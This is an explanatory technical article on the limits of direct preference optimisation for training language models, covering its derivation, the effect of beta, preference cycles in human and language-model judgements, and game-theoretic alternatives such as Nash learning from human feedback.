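# Limits of direct preference optimisation (DPO): conflicting preferences, implicit rewards and over-optimisation

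## What does direct preference optimisation do, and what does it assume?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to predict which answers people like, and then train the language model to score well with that network. DPO merges these two stages by training the language model directly on the comparisons.

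DPO spread quickly because it needs little compute and is easy to run. Lambert's teaching slides, *Lecture 6*, list Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a close variant. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, since most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

The case for DPO rests on a short piece of algebra showing that, under certain conditions, the one-stage and two-stage methods have the same best solution. Most of the failures in the later sections occur when one of those conditions does not hold.

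### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. For example, the prompt might be a long forum post with a request for a summary, and the answers might be two summaries, one of which an annotator has marked as better. According to Lambert, most DPO data now get their labels from a strong language model rather than a person.

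DPO treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over answers. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

People disagree about pairs, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so the theory needs a rule that connects the quality of answers with the chance of a given choice. DPO and RLHF both normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer one score, the reward $r(x,y)$. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance of preferring the first is

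$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Read backwards, the formula turns an observed share into a reward gap: the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, and for this reason comparisons can fix rewards only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, points out. That looseness turns out to be what makes DPO possible.

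### The two-stage objective

In the first stage of RLHF, developers train an explicit reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. They adjust it until the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. In the second stage they train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

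The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

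Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and a policy trained only to maximise reward ends up producing just a few high-scoring answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second reason. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% the other, an accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty produces the first answer every time.

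Stage two uses the most computing resources. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has to generate new answers throughout training, score them and adjust the policy, all while keeping several large networks in memory.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the stage-two objective and solves it on paper. Writing the KL divergence as an average, reversing the sign and dividing by $\beta$ turns the maximisation into

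$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that good answers gain weight and bad ones lose it. These products do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

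makes them a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This solution was known before DPO, but nobody could use it directly because the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every text the model could write.

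Rafailov and colleagues ran the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards, and in the difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the chance of each human choice that contains nothing except the probabilities of two language models. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^{*}$, and looking for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable, yields the DPO loss:

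$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two answers under each of the two models. Developers can compute the two from the frozen model in advance. Training involves no sampling and no second network.

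The quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is the implicit reward. It is positive for an answer that training has made more probable and negative for one that training has made less probable; at $\beta = 0.1$, a tenfold rise in probability counts for 0.23. Rafailov and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by writing rewards this way. Every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to the shift per prompt that comparisons cannot detect anyway, provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The theorem promises that such a policy exists as a mathematical object. Whether a particular neural network can represent it is a separate matter.

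### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair moves the model. Write $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of their log-probabilities under $\pi_\theta$, that is, the directions in which a change of the parameters raises each probability fastest. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\,(g_c - g_r)\big].$$

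Training steps go against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the parameters towards a higher probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the implicit reward of the rejected answer rises relative to that of the chosen answer. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. The weight is 0.1 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2.2 higher than the rejected answer's, and 0.9 when it is 2.2 lower. The leading $\beta$ scales the whole step.

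The weight matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without the weight, the model produced strings of one repeated word on the summarisation task.

### A worked example and the role of beta

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability one half under the reference model, and 80% of people prefer the first. The preference odds are 4 to 1, so the fitted reward gap is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. For any pair of answers, the formula for $\pi^{*}$ implies that the optimal log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. The reference log-odds are zero here, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimal odds are 4 to 1, the same as the split among people. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one.

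The gradient gives the same result. Four fifths of the labels push the first answer up and one fifth push it down, each with its own weight, and these effects balance when the implicit rewards differ by $\ln 4$. With a small $\beta$, the probabilities have to change a lot to produce that difference.

| Beta | Optimal odds if 80% prefer the first answer | Probability of the first answer | Optimal odds if 55% prefer it | Probability of the first answer |
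|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | about 10^60 to 1 | practically 100% | about 500 million to 1 | practically 100% |

The 80% example comes from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which also gives the general rule for two answers. Under the optimal policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $s^{1/\beta}$, where $s$ is the share of people who prefer that answer. The paper puts the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so the share is raised to a power between 10 and 100. Slocum and colleagues regard the result as a serious loss of diversity.

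Sharpening a majority of 80% into near certainty is the purpose of the training when one answer is right and the dissenting labels are mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but surely not to assert it in half of its answers. When the 20% have a legitimate preference of their own, however, the same sharpening is a fault because it nearly eliminates that preference from the model's answers. The effect is not specific to DPO, since the exact solution of the two-stage objective has the same exponent.

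Under this rule, the optimal odds also depend heavily on the reference model. Suppose it favours the second answer by 100 to 1, while the same 80% majority prefers the first. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal odds are still 25 to 1 in favour of the second answer, but at $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the first. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on such cases to dispute that the two methods are equivalent, which a section below discusses.

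Developers must choose $\beta$ with care. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper on DPO's reference model, names $\beta$ and the learning rate as the two most sensitive settings in its experiments and tries $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.1. Values of $\beta$ from different projects are not always comparable. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a $\beta$ of 5 for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, but its version of the loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. For a 200-token answer, the multiplier on the log-ratio of the whole answer is therefore 0.025.

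Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of the penalty's strength on a commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini. They ran DPO on multiple-choice questions about cultural values and always marked one side's answer as chosen, for instance the individualist one. For the same number of training steps, a weaker penalty left the model less able to take the opposite side when the prompt explicitly told it to. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value in their plots means a weaker penalty.) Every label in the DPO runs favoured the same side, so the experiment does not test how far DPO amplifies a narrow majority.

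RLHF with PPO penalises the policy at every step for its distance from the reference model, measured on answers that the policy has just produced. The DPO loss has no such penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, states that the constraint on this distance holds only at the optimal solution, not during training.

### What the 2023 paper claimed and tested

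Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, is stable, needs little computation, and performs at least as well as PPO with almost no tuning. They tested it on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The clearest test had GPT-2-large, a small model, continue film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the true reward was known. Across a range of settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating PPO runs that trained on the true reward. This is direct evidence that DPO can solve the stated objective well on a task where a single score generated all the comparisons.

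For summaries of Reddit posts, the team trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature (which controls randomness) of zero, where PPO did best, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not in the preference data, DPO beat the reference summaries in 36% of cases and PPO in 26%.

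The dialogue test, on a model of 2.8 billion parameters, is a weaker comparison of DPO with PPO. The team tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the original model before any preference training. They instead compared DPO with a compute-heavy stand-in for PPO, which generates 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better.

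The paper described its evidence on generalisation to new kinds of input as preliminary. It also left open how over-optimisation, the stage at which more training makes answers worse, would appear in a method without a separate reward model, and whether a slight decline late in its own dialogue runs was an instance of it.

### What the derivation assumes

The algebra uses true preference rates, but a dataset has a finite number of labels. Yang and colleagues formally assume that the error in the estimated rates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. A small $\beta$ magnifies the remaining error. Suppose that people are evenly split over two answers and that 100 of them label the pair. Chance alone will often produce a share of 45% or 55% for the first answer, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy then gives that answer a probability of 12% or 88% instead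 of 50%. Many datasets have only one label per pair. The observed share is then 0% or 100% whatever the true rate is, and the model can recover that rate only by pooling similar pairs. If it fails to pool them, the fitted gap has no finite value, and a later section shows how the penalty then loses its effect.

DPO also assumes that the preference data cover the relevant answers. Suppose the worked example had a third answer that no annotator had compared with anything. The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so a policy that gives the three answers 80%, 20% and almost nothing has practically the same loss as one that gives them 8%, 2% and 90%. Under the two-stage objective, which policy is better would depend on the reward of the third answer. DPO has no information about that reward, so the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalise. An explicit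 reward model also has to extrapolate here, but the second stage of RLHF at least generates such answers and scores them.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the closed-form solution also assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over answers for each prompt, independently of other prompts. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so changing one probability changes others. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO settles on the nearest available implicit reward even with unlimited labels, and which one is nearest depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

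DPO assumes that a true reward exists. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per answer explains every comparison, and standard DPO applies the same score to every annotator. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this assumption of uniform preferences as a source of bias towards majorities. Using a single score per answer also strongly constrains which preferences the model can fit. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, each pair's scores differ by $\ln 4$. A and C must then differ by $\ln 16$, which means odds of 16 to 1, so the model predicts that 94% of people prefer A to C. If the real figure is 60% or 30%, no set of three scores can fit all three comparisons.

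## What happens when preferences run in a circle?

Suppose again that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 80% prefer B to C. If 60% prefer A to C, Bradley-Terry scores fit badly, but the order A, B, C still agrees with the majority on every pair. If only 30% prefer A to C, the majority prefers C to A, so the majorities run in a circle and no order of the three answers agrees with all of them. Researchers call such preferences cyclic or intransitive.

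### The Condorcet paradox

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a prompt asks how to deal with a noisy neighbour, and the answers recommend a friendly talk (A), a mediator (B) and a formal letter (C). Three annotators rank them like this:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

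Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2 to 1. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it in elections.

If everyone's ranking is consistent, an even cycle cannot be stronger than this. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps round the circle, so the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200%. The percentages in the opening example with the 30% figure add up to 230%, so some of those annotators would have to contradict themselves.

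If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward model can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair, because A would have to score higher than itself. This is true whatever formula links scores to choices. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved the converse as well in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*: if no pair is exactly tied and the majorities contain no cycle, such a reward model exists. They also proved that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking trios is enough.

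Preferences can be free of cycles and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every loop of answers (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). In the neighbour example, each step has odds of 2 to 1, so the sum is $3\ln 2$, about 2.1. In the 80-80-60 example, the sum is about 2.4, although the majorities do not form a cycle.

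Strong stochastic transitivity lies between these two conditions, and some of the studies below test it. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as either of the other two.

| Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Prefer A to C | Do Bradley-Terry scores fit exactly? | Does strong transitivity hold? | Does some ranking match every majority? |
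|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 85% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | No | No | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | No | No | No |

Only the last row is a true cycle. Much of the published evidence for "intransitivity" concerns the two rows above it.

### What DPO learns from a cycle

If annotators compare all three pairs in the 2-to-1 cycle equally often, the loss has only one minimum, where the three implicit rewards are equal. At that point, the labels from A's comparisons with B push A up as much as those from its comparisons with C push it down, and the opposing pushes on B and C balance in the same way. Equal implicit rewards mean that the answers keep their relative probabilities from before training, so DPO returns the reference model.

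With this cycle, DPO returns the reference model at every value of $\beta$, whichever reference model is used. If the reference model gives A a probability of 90%, the trained model does too, even though two thirds of people prefer C to A. DPO would also return the reference model if everyone were indifferent and tossed a coin for each comparison, so a strong cycle and a three-way tie produce the same trained model.

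Now suppose that nobody compared C with A. The remaining data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a reward gap of $\ln 2$ between A and B and the same gap between B and C. If $\beta = 1$ and the three answers start out equally likely, A, B and C get weights of 4, 2 and 1, or probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. The fitted scores imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, but 67% prefer C to A. If the missing comparison were A with B instead, B would come first, and if it were B with C, C would come first.

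This can happen even when the comparison is not entirely missing. The next table gives the optimal DPO policy for unlimited labels and a reference model that assigns each option a probability of one third.

| How often annotators compare C with A, relative to each other pair | Probabilities of A, B and C at beta 1 | Probabilities of A, B and C at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
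| Half as often | 39%, 33%, 28% | 82%, 15%, 3% |
| One tenth as often | 51%, 31%, 18% | 99.4%, 0.6%, almost 0 |
| Never | 57%, 29%, 14% | 99.9%, 0.1%, almost 0 |

At the small values of $\beta$ that developers often use, a moderate imbalance in the data is enough to make the model strongly prefer one answer, even when the disagreement is symmetrical.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain the pattern with a theorem. Bradley-Terry training fits scores so that the predicted preference rates are as close as possible to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The weights do not affect the solution if some set of scores fits every pair and the comparisons connect all the answers. If no set of scores fits every pair, the solution is a compromise, and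 the weights determine which pairs it fits well.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data that Bradley-Terry fits exactly. The chosen answers come from one distribution and the rejected answers come independently from another, for example a good generator and a bad one. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Such data cannot contain a cycle, but the labels indicate which generator wrote each answer, and people may still have cyclic preferences over those answers.

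Real preference data are usually closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the possible answers to a prompt are practically unlimited and that the data cover only a sparse set of comparisons. A dataset with one pair per prompt cannot show a loop, even though people may have cyclic preferences over the answers to that prompt.

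### How often should cycles occur in theory?

The probability of a cycle depends on how annotators' rankings vary. Suppose three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 12 (5.6%) produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues simulated populations in which the share of people holding each of the six rankings varied at random, and found cycles in about 6% of them.

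The number of trios grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers form 120 trios, so three annotators with random rankings produce between six and seven cyclic trios on average. Liu and colleagues proved that, for any panel of three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Their proof covers completely random rankings and the Luce model, in which some answers are more popular than others. Each answer in this model has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The proof requires the weights to stay within fixed bounds as more answers are added.

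They conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences, but the theorem supports this less strongly than it may seem. Under the Luce model, the chance that one annotator prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is $i$'s weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough annotators, the majorities follow the weights, and no cycle remains among answers with different weights. The theorem's cycles arise because a panel of fixed size judges more and more answers, until chance produces a cycle. This is a good reason to expect cycles in the majority votes of a small panel, but it does not show that a large population's preferences are cyclic or that the best answers are part of a cycle.

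### Evidence from human votes

Much of the human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models and found that any set of scores would leave at least 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained. Some unexplained variation always arises by chance, so Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in only about 0.8% of them.

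Xing's result is good evidence that Bradley-Terry is not exactly right for these votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise. The 2-to-1 cycle in the neighbour example would lose 0.08 bits per comparison, about sixty times the corrected figure. No single trio of models formed a clear cycle. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence was weaker, with a p-value of 0.06.

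In a much larger analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found errors that can occur without cycles. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. The researchers attribute this to voters deciding on the few details that differ between near-copies. Correcting for the effect improved the predicted odds but hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) does count cycles, and reports 393 cyclic trios of models in Arena data. This raw count includes trios of closely matched models, where a few votes either way can create a cycle.

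All these results compare models rather than individual answers, and each model's win rate combines many prompts and voters. Models could form a cycle because each is strong on a different kind of prompt, even if people's preferences are consistent on every prompt. Cycles on individual prompts could also cancel out when researchers pool the votes. The Arena analyses lack the data for a direct test, which would need at least three answers to the same prompt and many human judgements on every pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human judgements on long answers to questions, but it reports rates of cyclic choices only for language-model judges.

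Sparse data also make it hard to show that cycles are absent. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests assume transitivity, so a failure to find cycles may only mean that there were too few data. Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity is violated and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. It needs repeated comparisons of every pair, and the simulations use between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair. Most preference datasets have missing pairs, and Toyoda leaves such designs to future work.

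### Evidence from language-model judges

Language models now label most DPO data, so cycles in their judgements matter as much as cycles in human ones. The models' cycles are also easier to measure, because researchers can have a model compare every pair of responses.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to the same instructions from four trios of other models, chosen for large or small differences in quality. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive judgements on 4% to 8% of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. Jahan and colleagues found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers.

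Part of this comes from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three judgements on over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias cannot be the only cause. When Xu and colleagues averaged the judgements over both orders and all instructions, they found no outright cycle among 20 models.

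*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models and finds that more capable ones have fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on its Quora data. When models with strong position bias were excluded, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. The trend is consistent with the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it may partly reflect the weaker models' position bias.

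Some inconsistencies are structured like the Condorcet paradox. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters to compare every pair among 50 items. The tasks covered jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, violations of strong transitivity exceeded what noise around a single ranking could explain, and they remained significant when the team held the wording and order of the prompts fixed. In one full cycle, GPT-OSS 20B was asked whom a runaway car should hit, and it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

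Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves like a group of voters, with each sampled choice following one of several consistent rankings. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the choices better than one with a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers. The explanation is incomplete, because on three of the four tasks the method found only one ranking for Gemma 3 12B, although that model's choices violated strong transitivity there too.

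Together, these studies suggest that true cycles affect a minority of prompts, mostly those with answers of similar quality. For these prompts, it may matter little which answer the model gives, unless the answers differ on something people care about, as they do in moral and political questions.

### Alignment as a game

The main alternative to scores is to work with the preference rates directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), from Google DeepMind, treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is a policy that solves

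$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Since both players have the same options, the best guaranteed win rate is one half. A policy that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium strategy: no other policy beats it on average.

In the neighbour example, suppose the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rates against opponents that always give the same answer are

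$$\text{against A: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac{c-b}{6}, \qquad \text{against B: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a-c}{6}, \qquad \text{against C: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac{b-a}{6}.$$

For all three win rates to be at least one half, $c$ must be at least $b$, $a$ at least $c$, and $b$ at least $a$, so each must be one third. With balanced comparisons, DPO also gives each response one third if the reference model does. If the reference model instead gives A 90% and the others 5% each, DPO keeps those probabilities, and an opponent that always gives C wins 64% of the time.

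Voting theorists have long called this solution maximal lotteries, a rule that picks a winner by a weighted draw when no option beats all the others. Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, the solution is a single answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. Such an answer can exist even when the answers below it form a cycle. A policy from Nash learning therefore varies its answers only when there is no overall winner, and always gives the same answer if that answer beats every other by even 51% to 49%.

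Finding the equilibrium is harder than defining it. In one widely used approach, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the current model's own answers. Training then raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers that of the others. If training starts from the policy with 90% on A, C wins 64% of the time and B 36%, so probability moves from B to C. Once C has most of the probability, B starts to win, and after that A. The policies can keep circling the equilibrium of equal thirds, even if their average gets close to it.

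Several algorithms are designed to stop the circling. Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trains the policy against a blend of its current and initial versions. The final policy provably converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises distance from the starting model, but the proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the more realistic case of policies with shared parameters. It shows that simple self-play converges with high probability in this case, but also identifies a possible instability. To address this, it proposes solving a series of easier games, each of which keeps the policy close to the previous game's solution.

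### Preference models that can represent cycles

A game needs a preference model that can represent cycles, which an ordinary reward model can't do because it gives each answer a single score. The simplest option is a network that reads both answers together and predicts which one people prefer. Comparing every pair among 100 candidate answers this way takes 4,950 predictions, whereas a reward model needs only 100 scores.

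A general preference model largely avoids this drawback by giving each answer $i$ a vector $v_i$ of numbers instead of a single score. It computes the log-odds of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ as $v_i^{\top} W v_j$, where the matrix $W$ makes the sign flip when the answers are swapped. With vectors of two numbers, the answers can be points on a circle, and the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three points 120 degrees apart reproduce the neighbour example exactly if the scaling factor is 0.8.

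In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a general preference model with two-number vectors cannot represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats them all. Longer vectors can do so for some cycles, but no fixed length works for all of them. The team's own model adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic term, so a clearly superior answer can have a high reward.

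On RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge answers, the combined model built on Gemma-2B-it (2 billion parameters) scored about 1.2% higher than both Bradley-Terry and general preference models. Huang and colleagues then used it as the judge in a self-play method that introduces the cyclic term gradually. The best policy had a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard. Both results were better than those of SPPO with a Bradley-Terry or general preference model as the judge.

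These comparisons show that the whole system works better, but not how much of the gain comes from handling cycles, because the combined model is more flexible than a single score in other ways and the training schedule differs. AlpacaEval also relies on a language-model judge that compares each policy with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried 20 different opponents, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

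The remedy was to have the judge compare every model with every other and fit ordinary Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. When the comparisons are complete and balanced, a single score per model can still give a good ranking even though the judge is sometimes intransitive. This is useful evidence for researchers who doubt that cycles justify a new training method, although it concerns ranking 20 models, not training a policy.

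### Objections to the game approach

The equilibrium in the neighbour example gives different users different advice at random. Language models sample their answers anyway, and Liu and colleagues regard the variety as a benefit because it preserves minority preferences. But whichever answer a user receives, two thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative. Randomness is also unsuitable for prompts where a developer wants a consistent policy, such as requests for medical advice.

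Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that the equilibrium does not reflect how many people hold each view. With two answers, an answer's probability jumps from 0 to 1 when its support rises from just under half to just over half. RLHF has the same fault when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a penalty, the probability changes more smoothly under both methods.

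An answer can also lose probability in the equilibrium when it gains support, which voting theorists call a failure of monotonicity. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The equilibrium gives A 29%, B 57% and C 14%. If a further 10% of people come to prefer A to B and no other preferences change, A falls to 22% and C rises to 33%. A loses probability because B, the only answer that beats C, has become weaker. This result would be hard to justify to the people who switched to A.

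A practical objection to self-play methods is that they bring back much of the computation that DPO removed, because they have to generate new answers in each round and evaluate them with a preference model.

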